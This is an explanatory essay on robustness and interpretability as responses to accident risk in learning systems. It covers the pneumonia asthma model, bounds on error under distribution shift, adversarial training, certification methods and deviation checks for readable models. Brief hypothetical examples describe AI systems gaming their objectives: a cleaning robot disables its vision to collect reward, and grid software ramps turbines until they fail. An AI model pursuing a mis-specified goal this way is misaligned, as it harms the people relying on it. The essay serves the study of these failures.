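# Interpretability and robustness as responses to accident risk in learning systems

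## Accidents in learning systems and the two proposed remedies

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Such systems estimate patients' risks in hospitals, steer vehicles, and write and run software for companies. In AI research, an accident is harm that a learning system causes without anyone intending it or misusing the system. Researchers often propose two technical remedies. One is robustness, the ability to keep behaving acceptably when conditions differ from those in training or when someone supplies hostile inputs. The other is interpretability, which is insight into how and why a system behaves as it does.

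The definition of an accident goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper describes accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" and sorts them by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example. First, the designer may have written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded for finding no mess can collect the reward by disabling its own vision. Second, the designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, as when the robot must tell rubbish from belongings but can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything. Third, the objective may be right but the training data may cause the problem. A robot that learned on factory floors to use harsh cleaning materials could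 do a lot of harm with them in an office.

Misuse falls outside the definition because someone intends the harm, but sources draw the boundary differently. Amodei and colleagues distinguish security, as when a criminal fools a legitimate face-recognition system, from abuse, as when a criminal trains a program to break into websites. They treat both as related to accidents but separate from them. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, count attacks on legitimate systems as accidents. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, insurgents paint patterns on school buses that make an air force's targeting software mark the buses as enemy vehicles. Sources also disagree about carelessness. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* excludes the careless use of a system that functions correctly,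 but Arnold and Toner include a tanker captain who stops posting a lookout because the ship's vision system is usually right.

### What a good average leaves out

To build a model, a developer starts from past cases. Each case pairs some inputs x, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, with an outcome y, such as whether the patient died. The developer chooses a family of candidate functions and a loss L, a number that grows as a prediction h(x) moves away from the true y. Training is a search through the family for the function with the lowest average loss over the m cases:

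(1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

That function is the model. As m grows, the average loss approaches the expected loss over the whole population from which the cases were drawn. The training distribution is the range of situations in that population and how often each occurs. Developers usually hold back a random share of the cases and report how well the model does on them.

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, describes what this procedure misses when people's lives depend on the answer. The training cases may come from a different population than the one the system will serve, a mismatch called distribution shift. Even with the right population, some kinds of cases are so rare that the data contain no examples of them, and the output for those cases depends entirely on assumptions built into the choice of function family. Mathematical results about averages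 also guarantee little for a small number of cases. If doctors will use a model on only a handful of patients, Varshney argues, its largest error matters more than its mean error. Finally, the loss measures a distance between numbers, which may have little to do with how badly people are hurt.

If one patient in a thousand has some condition and the model is wrong about every one of them, its overall accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point. Arnold and Toner make the same point about checking a sample of a system's decisions by hand. The sample may show acceptable behaviour on average, but it gives no confidence about extreme cases, and the amount of testing needed rises steeply as failures get rarer.

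Models that perform badly under distribution shift often show no sign of it. Amodei and colleagues describe speech recognisers, trained on clean recordings, that did badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their mistakes. A diagnostic model with the same flaw could be so confident in a wrong answer that nobody flags the case for a doctor. Amodei and colleagues therefore argue that a model in new conditions should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person.

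Statisticians have a standard correction for distributional shift when only the mix of inputs changes and the link from inputs to outcomes stays fixed. It weights each training case by p\*(x)/p₀(x), its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. Amodei and colleagues note that these weights become very unreliable when the two distributions are far apart. They also call the assumption of a fixed link "untestable", which means the correction can fail without warning.

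### Two places to intervene

On this account, an accident happens when a model contains a rule that nobody knows about and someone uses the model in an untested situation where the rule gives a harmful answer. Engineers can make good behaviour hold across more situations (robustness) or find out what the rule is (interpretability). Robustness work does not require knowing the rule, but engineers have to guess which situations will come up. Interpretability work avoids that guess but requires someone who can look at the rule and recognise that it is wrong.

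Robustness to natural shift is the ability to handle changes that nobody caused deliberately. Arnold and Toner imagine a phone app for spotting skin cancer that misses cancers on dark skin because its developer trained and tested it mainly on northern Europeans. They also imagine a windstorm that knocks out sensors at a chemical plant, after which the control software keeps reporting that it is safe to leave the exhaust vents open. Robustness to hostile inputs is harder to achieve. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model err. In a well-known case that Arnold and Toner cite, researchers got vision systems to ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs. Because an attacker searches for a model's weakest point, a low error rate under natural shift is poor evidence that the model will withstand an attack.

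Interpretability covers three rather different activities. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), another CSET brief, begins with models that a person can read directly. Its example predicts salary by multiplying age by one number and years of schooling by another, so comparing the two numbers shows how the model works. Deep neural networks have millions or billions of such numbers, none tied to a single input. Anyone can print these numbers out, but Rudner and Toner explain that it is hard to connect them to concepts people care about, such as why the network mistook a cat for a dog.

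For networks, researchers therefore use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the network gives its output. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to its classification. One map that Rudner and Toner reproduce shows a network identifying a sailboat partly by the sea around it. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the world at large. Mechanistic interpretability studies the network's internal representations and computations. Early work found that some layers of an image classifier respond to lines, later layers to textures, and still later ones to objects. In 2021, Rudner and Toner doubted that such pictures help an operator judge whether a classifier is accurate, fair or reliable, and they advised staying with simpler models whenever possible.

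### The pneumonia model

The most cited illustration of the argument comes from a mid-1990s medical project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. In *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule-based decision support models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) imagined a physician who was unsure about a patient and consulted the model.

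In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used data on 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, with 46 facts about each. They trained eight kinds of model on a random 70 percent of the patients and tested them on the rest. The results looked excellent. Among the roughly 30 percent of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5 percent died. But the researchers wanted to know which patients could safely stay at home, and their data covered only hospital inpatients.

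On one of the project's datasets, a rule-learning program learned the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that asthmatic patients who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule described the records accurately, but using it to decide whom to send home would be dangerous, because asthmatics are at much higher risk without hospital treatment.

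In use, the model would have given an asthmatic patient a low score, and a doctor who followed it would have withheld the care that had produced the low score. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) concludes that such patients would have lost priority for hospital beds. The test results could not have revealed this, because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same care. The asthma rule therefore improved the model's accuracy on them. Reweighting the data would not have helped either, because the model's advice would have changed the link between asthma and death even if the mix of patients stayed the same.

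Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived.) But the project judged the networks too risky for a clinical trial. The team inferred that the networks had learned the asthma rule because the rule learner had, though nobody had seen it inside a network. They knew several ways to remove that rule, such as dropping the asthma variable, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. For example, if pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. So the project chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a form that a person could correct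 by changing one weight.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up a separate curve for each variable, plus a few terms for pairs of variables:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A doctor can inspect each curve separately. Each one-point increase in the score more than doubles the odds of death. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on these data. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees, two methods that combine many decision trees into a model nobody can read. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* also reports that the readable model matched the best of the project's old neural networks.

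The asthma pattern was visible in the model, and deleting the term removed it. The curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the 1990s team had not recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. *GAM Changer* (2021) uses data on the same patients and reports another odd pattern, in which predicted risk falls for people over 100. Two opaque models trained on the data also have this pattern, but it is harder to detect in them.

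Finding the model's rule about asthma did not reveal what the correct rule should be. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) sets the effect of asthma to zero and calls this edit conservative because asthma arguably should raise the risk. The records cannot show by how much. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a variable for the care each patient received and retraining, after which asthma would probably raise the predicted risk. The model would still depend on the few asthmatic patients who did not receive intensive care. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations, and that adding or removing a variable can change the shape of the other curves.

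The case shows how such an accident can arise, but not how often, and no patient came to harm because nobody used the networks. The model was also relatively easy to read, because it had only 46 variables, with names that any doctor understands. When Caruana and colleagues applied the same method to hospital readmissions, with 3,956 variables, they showed the model's reasoning for three patients instead of explaining the whole model. Caruana (2017) still argued in a later talk that even with a million patients and a test AUC of 0.95, a medical model is not safe to deploy until a human expert can understand and edit it.

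### From engineering safety to the CSET briefs

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), which extends an earlier paper by Varshney, draws partly on the pneumonia study to develop a more general theory. It borrows safety engineering's definition of safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown because people lack knowledge they could in principle obtain. Ordinary training reduces risk but ignores epistemic uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh then apply four strategies that engineers use in other fields to machine learning.

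| Strategy | Elsewhere in engineering | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keep hydrogen out of an airship | Use a model people can read; drop inputs that do not cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | Build for more than the planned load | Choose the model that does least badly in the worst of the possible conditions |
| Safe fail | Fuses; dead man's switches on trains | Let the model decline to answer and hand the case to a person |
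| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Guide non-specialist users; open the data to public audit |

In this scheme, interpretability is a means to robustness, because people who can read a model can remove the parts that will not hold when conditions change. Varshney and Alemzadeh give an example from IBM, where they were predicting which employees would resign. A readable set of rules turned out to rely on a pattern that would not continue, since it came from contracts that had bound staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. They deny that post-hoc explanation offers inherent safety, because the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions.

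They also see a problem with safe fail. Models commonly decline to answer when a case lies close to the boundary between two classes, but distance from the boundary means very little where there are no training data. They recommend always sending a case to a person when it has a rare combination of traits, like that of the one IBM employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion.

Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project reached similar technical priorities in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but his concern was future systems that might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He said these risks did not apply to the AI of the day. He separated accidents from misuse and attributed accidents mainly to a mismatch between the goals programmers intend and those they formally specify, and to failure to detect and respond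 to a major change of context. His list of useful research included transparency and "robustness against or at least detection of large changes in input distribution". He thought a global catastrophe of this kind was unlikely overall but important given the stakes.

The pairing of interpretability and robustness was not yet settled in 2016. Amodei and colleagues made distribution shift one of their five accident problems, but they listed transparency among related topics, next to privacy and fairness. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind built small test environments and sorted the problems into two groups, robustness and specification, with no separate category for understanding the agent. Each environment scores the agent on a measure of safe behaviour that is hidden from it. A failure is a robustness problem if the reward the agent sees matches this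 measure, and a specification problem if it does not.

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance in a blog post. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced the post to other researchers, and the CSET briefs brought the division to policymakers in 2021. In CSET's overview, assurance means ensuring that a system's operators can readily analyse and understand it. Rudner and Toner present interpretability as one means to that end. For Arnold and Toner, assurance also requires that people can monitor and control a system while it runs. They imagine ambulance dispatchers who notice software sending every patient to a few hospitals but do nothing, because its odd decisions have always turned out well before.

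### The problem that stays on the list

Specification means stating what the system is supposed to do, in a reward, a loss or instructions. Each of these accounts includes it in some form, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still gives it its own heading. According to CSET's brief on the subject, some tasks are fairly easy to describe, such as finding the traffic lights in a picture, but designers struggle to express their intentions for many others in precise mathematical language.

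Two scenarios in Arnold and Toner show the difference between robustness and specification. A power company uses software to control when its plants run. In the first scenario, an engineer accidentally feeds simulated data into a public feed, and the software calculates that the grid has a huge surplus of energy and shuts down several major plants, causing a blackout. A year later, the company is running a new version with checks that discard faulty data. A few months after that, during a long heat wave, the new version earns large profits by constantly ramping the turbines up and down until dozens of them fail, because its objective doesn't account for wear. The data were correct this time, so more robustness would only have made the software optimize the same objective more dependably.

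Interpretability might have helped the second time, if an engineer had noticed that wear did not affect the decisions. But the engineer would have needed to know already that wear mattered, and then to write a better objective. Safety engineers also object that many accidents arise from the organisation around a model, which none of the three headings describes well.

The pneumonia model counts as a robustness failure because its predictions would have stopped holding once the patients went home. It is also a specification failure because the designers wanted to know who would survive without hospital care but trained the model to predict who would die in the hospital.

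## What can be proved about robustness, interpretability and rare failures

Good average performance can hide rare failures. To show that a system is safe, a developer can either test it long enough for rare failures to appear or prove something about it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have learned a good deal about what each approach can show, but most of their results depend on assumptions that someone has to check by non-mathematical means.

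### How much a clean test record is worth

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean record becomes implausible. By convention, "implausible" means less than one chance in twenty, so the largest plausible p satisfies

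(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small clinical trials, gives the exact bound after n clean trials as p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the exact bound and this approximation both come to 0.3 percent. After ten, the exact bound is 26 percent and the approximation is 30 percent.

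Statisticians call this a bound with 95 percent confidence. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a run this long without failures would occur less than one time in twenty. This is a weaker claim than a 95 percent probability that the system is safe, which would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before they apply the rule. A trial with no recorded failures supports the bound only if someone would have noticed a failure.

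Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet does no worse, its developer would have to drive it without a single death for

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

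A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years, even if nobody died. If one person died, the same binomial reasoning would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

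When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles without a death. By the 3/n rule, that record ruled out only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one can provide useful evidence about their rates. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety with respect to deaths, and that this problem grows as the cars improve.

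The derivation also assumes that p stays the same. A software update produces a different system, so strictly speaking the count starts again. The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If one mile in a thousand was on ice, 275 million miles without a death include only 275,000 icy ones, and the bound for ice is about 1.09 deaths per 100,000 miles, a thousand times weaker. Similarly, a bound computed from the pneumonia project's test patients would have covered only people in hospital.

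### Error under distribution shift

Can a developer say anything about new conditions without testing in them? The standard answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that a company trains on the mail of its current users and then gives to a new user, whose mail looks different. For a model h that sorts cases into two classes, they prove that

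error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ

Ordinary testing measures the error in the old setting. The second term, ½d, measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings, relative to the family of functions from which the developer chose the model. Any two functions in the family may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and ½d is the largest possible difference between those two rates. Developers can estimate d without knowing any correct answers in the new setting by labeling the old inputs 0 and the new inputs 1, then training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does little better than chance, d is small. The full theorem adds a correction for estimating d from a sample, which shrinks as the number of cases grows but is larger for more flexible families of functions.

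The last term, λ, is the combined error across both settings of g, the function in the family for which that total is lowest. It is small only if some function in the family does well in both settings. λ appears in the bound because the proof compares the model with g. The model's error in the new setting is at most g's error there plus the rate at which the two disagree there. That rate is at most ½d higher than in the old setting, where the model and g can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. The model's error in the new setting is therefore at most its error in the old setting, plus ½d, plus g's errors in the two settings, which add up to λ.

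Nobody can measure λ without correct answers from the new setting. Suppose, to exaggerate the pneumonia case, that the patients sent home are exactly like the patients in hospital, that 10 percent of them have asthma, and that every asthmatic survives in hospital and dies at home. The inputs have not changed, so d is zero, and a model that is perfect in hospital has an old error of zero. Although both measurable terms are zero, any single function must be wrong about asthmatics in one of the two settings, so λ is at least 10 percent. The hospital model predicts that asthmatics will survive, so it is wrong about the 10 percent of patients at home who have asthma.

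Ben-David and colleagues allow the link between inputs and outcomes to change, whereas the reweighting correction assumes it stays fixed. Their λ accounts for any such change. They usually expect λ to be small, which seems reasonable for spam, since users mostly agree about what spam is. When λ is large, no training on old data alone can be expected to work. The remedy is to collect some correct answers from the new setting and train on a weighted mixture, with weight α on the new cases and 1 − α on the old ones. The weighted error then differs from the error in the new setting by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). Putting all the weight on the new cases removes this gap, but the developer may have too few of them to train a good model. In Ben-David and colleagues' experiments on sentiment classification, an intermediate weight did best.

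The bound is an upper limit on average error, so a large value doesn't show that the model will fail, and a small value doesn't rule out rare failures.

### Training against the worst case

With hostile inputs, the shift has an author, and an average over likely conditions is the wrong measure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start by writing down what the attacker may do. For each input x there is a set S of permitted changes. With pictures, S might allow the attacker to alter every pixel by at most some small amount ε. Training then looks for the model settings θ that solve

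min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing a model whose loss is small even after that change. If the whole expression is close to zero, no permitted change fools the model on the cases the expression covers. Training a model this way is called adversarial training.

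In practice, the developer finds δ by a search called projected gradient descent. Starting from a random point near the picture, the program works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then changes each pixel by a small step in that direction. If the result falls outside the permitted set, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted point. After several rounds, the developer trains the network on the altered picture as if it were an ordinary example.

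The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum loss, but a search only shows that the maximum is at least as high as the highest loss it found. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual pictures, and the losses it reached were tightly clustered with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that attacks using the same kind of information would do no better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist. Adversarial training therefore has a precise goal, but the networks it produces have only been shown to do well in tests against known attacks and have not been proved robust.

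### The price of robustness in accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes networks less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial problem in which this loss is unavoidable, whatever the training method.

Each case in the problem has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first feature equals the label 95 percent of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are d further features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one of these features is almost useless for predicting the label. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label more than 99 percent of the time. An ordinary training method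 will therefore rely on the weak features, because the first feature is right only 95 percent of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here. The attacker moves each weak feature toward the wrong label, shifting its mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average then gives the wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attacker.

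Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes. If the first feature is right with probability p, and a classifier is wrong on a share δ of ordinary cases, then under attack it is right on at most

p / (1 − p) × δ

of them. With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99 percent ordinary accuracy is right at most 19 percent of the time under attack, and one with 96 percent ordinary accuracy at most 76 percent.

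The multiplier arises because the attack makes the weak features of a +1 case look exactly like those of an ordinary −1 case. The first feature is still +1 in 95 percent of attacked +1 cases, but it is also +1 in 5 percent of ordinary −1 cases. The classifier cannot distinguish these two groups, so it can classify the attacked cases correctly only by misclassifying the ordinary ones. Each percentage point of ordinary error therefore adds at most 19 points of accuracy under attack. More data wouldn't help, because even a classifier based on the exact distribution would face the same tradeoff.

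Real data may not look like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures how far apart the classes are in four standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the closest two training pictures from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks in robustness experiments usually change each value by at most 0.031. The other three collections have similar gaps once a few duplicate or very noisy pictures are removed.

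If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a perfect classifier exists that is also robust to any change smaller than r. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An attacker who moves it by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so its own class remains the closest. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. In the artificial problem, the classes are not separated because the bell curves overlap, and the attacker must be able to move each weak feature by the full distance between its two means.

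Their classifier requires a list of every possible picture in each class, though, which no developer has. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) shows how much this can matter. In its construction, all the features but one are random values of +1 or −1, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to each combination. The remaining feature is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. A learner can get perfect accuracy by reading that sign, but an attacker can set the tiny feature to zero. A classifier that used the table instead would be robust, but learning the table takes an enormous number of examples. With 27 features, the table has 2²⁶ entries, about 67 million, and a million training examples fill in at most 1.5 percent of them. Any learning method can only guess the rest, so its accuracy under attack, averaged over all such tables, stays below 51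 percent.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, give the most precise result in robustness's favour. They compare the boundaries that the most accurate possible classifier and the best robust classifier draw between two classes. If the attacker can move inputs by up to ε and the classifiers can take any shape, the two boundaries are never further apart than a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the original boundary is smooth. Even a small distance between the boundaries can change the error a lot if many cases lie near them. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, not only linear ones as Morris and colleagues say. The two results don't conflict, because Morris and colleagues assume that the data have a continuous density, whereas the first feature in Tsipras and colleagues'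 artificial problem takes only two values.

Their version for finite data also needs many examples to achieve robustness, on the order of ε^(−Cd), where d is the number of features and C lies between 1.5 and 3. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 features. These are worst-case figures, and real pictures have structure that makes learning easier, but they suggest that a shortage of data explains the lost accuracy better than an unavoidable tradeoff between accuracy and robustness does. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that trained networks resisted attacks on their training pictures much better than attacks on new ones.

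### Certificates

Adversarial training does not rule out undiscovered attacks. A certificate rules them out for a stated range of inputs by proving that the model's output cannot change anywhere within that range. More generally, for any precisely stated property, a verifier can either prove that a network satisfies it over a range of inputs or produce an input that violates it.

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a well-known verifier, in 2017. It works on networks built from nodes that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the node's inputs. Each node is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs z. Once the verifier fixes which nodes are on, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest and smallest values.

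A toy network with one input x between 0 and 1 has two nodes, a = max(0, 2x − 1) and b = max(0, 1 − 2x), and outputs a + b. Checking the four on/off patterns of the nodes proves that the output never exceeds 1. The nodes cannot both be on, because x would have to be both above and below one half. Both are off only when x is exactly one half, and the output is then 0. With only a on, the output is 2x − 1, and with only b on, it is 1 − 2x, both of which are at most 1 for x between 0 and 1. These cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, which no amount of testing could do.

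A network with 300 nodes has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. According to Stanford HAI's *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019), an overview of research at the university, the main idea of Reluplex is to avoid examining patterns that can never occur. Reluplex could handle a network with eight layers and 300 nodes, up from a single layer of 10 to 20 nodes with earlier tools.

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. In one scenario, the other aircraft approaches from the left and the network should advise a strong right turn. Reluplex proved in an hour and a half that the network does so in every case the scenario covers. In another, the two aircraft are at different altitudes and the system has already advised a weak left turn. The network should now advise either another weak left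 or no change of course. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network advised something else. Stanford HAI reports that a different network later corrected the fault. The second result is arguably more useful to engineers because it gave them an exact failure to reproduce and fix.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete. A single run of the network is enough to check a proposed violating input, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is in general as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Unless P equals NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no verifier can handle every network in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, though particular networks may still be easy to verify. Prach and Lampert note that computing the share of test inputs on which a network is both correct and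 robust is also NP-hard, and that even approximating it is difficult.

Researchers have therefore looked for networks and procedures that allow certification with little computation. One approach is to build every layer so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs. If an attacker moves the input by at most ε in straight-line distance, the network's list of class scores also moves by at most ε, and the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2 × ε. With ε = 36/255, a common choice, a correct class that leads by more than 0.2 is certain to keep its lead. The check takes a single run of the network. Prach and Lampert consider this the most practical method with guarantees, although such networks still perform much worse than researchers hoped, even on simple pictures.

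Another approach, randomized smoothing, treats the network as a sealed box, so it works for networks of any size that one can afford to run many times. The procedure adds random noise to the input, asks the network for a class, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues gave the standard guarantee in 2019. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the two most frequent classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, then the answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the input by less than

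radius = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. The formula follows from limits on how much the two probabilities can change when an attacker moves the input, which is the centre of the noise. If the input moves by a distance r, the leading class's probability can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), and the runner-up's can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ). The radius is the value of r at which these two limits are equal.

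Prach and Lampert use σ = 1/8. Suppose the network answers "cat" on 90 percent of the noisy copies and "dog" on 5 percent. The two points on the bell curve are 1.28 and −1.64, and the radius is 0.0625 × 2.93, or about 0.18. An attacker who spread a change of this size evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture could change each value by less than one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. If the attacker changed only one value, that value could move by about 47 steps.

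The developer has to estimate p₁ and p₂ by sampling, so the 3/n rule applies again. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the answer "cat", the developer can be 95 percent confident only that at least 99.7 percent of all noisy copies would. That limits the radius to about 0.34, and ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 0.43. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the pictures harder to classify. The guarantee covers the answer from the vote, not the answer the network would give from a single run on the original picture.

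None of these certificates shows that an answer is correct. If the network confidently mistakes a dog for a cat, the developer can certify that it will keep making that mistake under any small change to the image.

### How far a readable model can stray

Varshney and Alemzadeh argued that readable models are inherently safer because people can inspect them. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a group at IBM that includes Varshney, turned this into a quantity one can compute. They compare a new model f with a reference model f₀ that people already regard as safe, and look for the input on which the two differ most:

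maximum deviation = max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

D measures the difference between two outputs, such as two predicted probabilities. The reference could be a scoring system that doctors have used for decades or an earlier version of a medical device that a regulator has approved. C, the certification set, contains every input the model might conceivably meet, however unlikely, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. Because the calculation ignores how often inputs occur, a disagreement about one patient in a million counts as much as any other.

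With decision trees, the calculation is easy. A tree divides patients into groups, called leaves, and gives everyone in a leaf the same prediction. So it is enough to compare each leaf of one tree with each leaf of the other and skip the pairs that no patient could belong to. Suppose a hospital's trusted tree gives patients under 65 a 5 percent risk of death and older patients 20 percent. A new tree, trained on hospital records, gives asthmatics 3 percent, other patients under 50 a risk of 4 percent, and everyone else 18 percent. The differences, in percentage points, are:

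| New tree | Under 65 (trusted tree: 5%) | 65 and over (trusted tree: 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma: 3% | 2 | 17 |
| No asthma, under 50: 4% | 1 | No such patients |
| No asthma, 50 and over: 18% | 13 | 2 |

The maximum deviation is 17 points, for older patients with asthma. Five comparisons cover every possible patient, and they reveal the dangerous rule. If the certification set had left out people over 65, the search would have found the maximum deviation among patients between 50 and 64 without asthma instead. If the trusted tree had contained the same asthma rule, as the pneumonia project's logistic regression did, there would have been no deviation to find.

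Finding the worst disagreement between two trees takes at most as many comparisons as the product of their numbers of leaves. For additive models like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, the search can treat each variable separately, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of variables. Forests of many trees are harder, and the search may have to stop with only upper and lower limits on the worst disagreement. For models that can only be queried, Wei and colleagues rely on general search methods with much weaker guarantees, and they leave specialised methods for neural networks to future work. Readable models are therefore safer in the concrete sense that their worst disagreements are easier to find.

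A model that is easier to read does not necessarily deviate less from the reference model. In one experiment by Wei and colleagues, the upper limit on a random forest's deviation fell as they added trees, even though the forest became harder to read. A large deviation is also not always a fault. On a dataset about incomes, the search found an odd dip in the new model's curve for people who reported capital losses of around 1,600 to 1,760 dollars, which may well be an artefact. On mortgage data, the new model gave a lot of weight to whether an applicant had requested preapproval, and so favoured some people whose debts were too high by the reference tree's criteria. In a third case, the reference tree gave everyone in a large group the same 65 percent chance of approval, while the new model distinguished between them in sensible ways, so an expert might reasonably side with the new model.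 Wei and colleagues therefore see the calculation as a way to decide what people should examine, and advise against choosing models by this number alone.

### Limits on explaining networks

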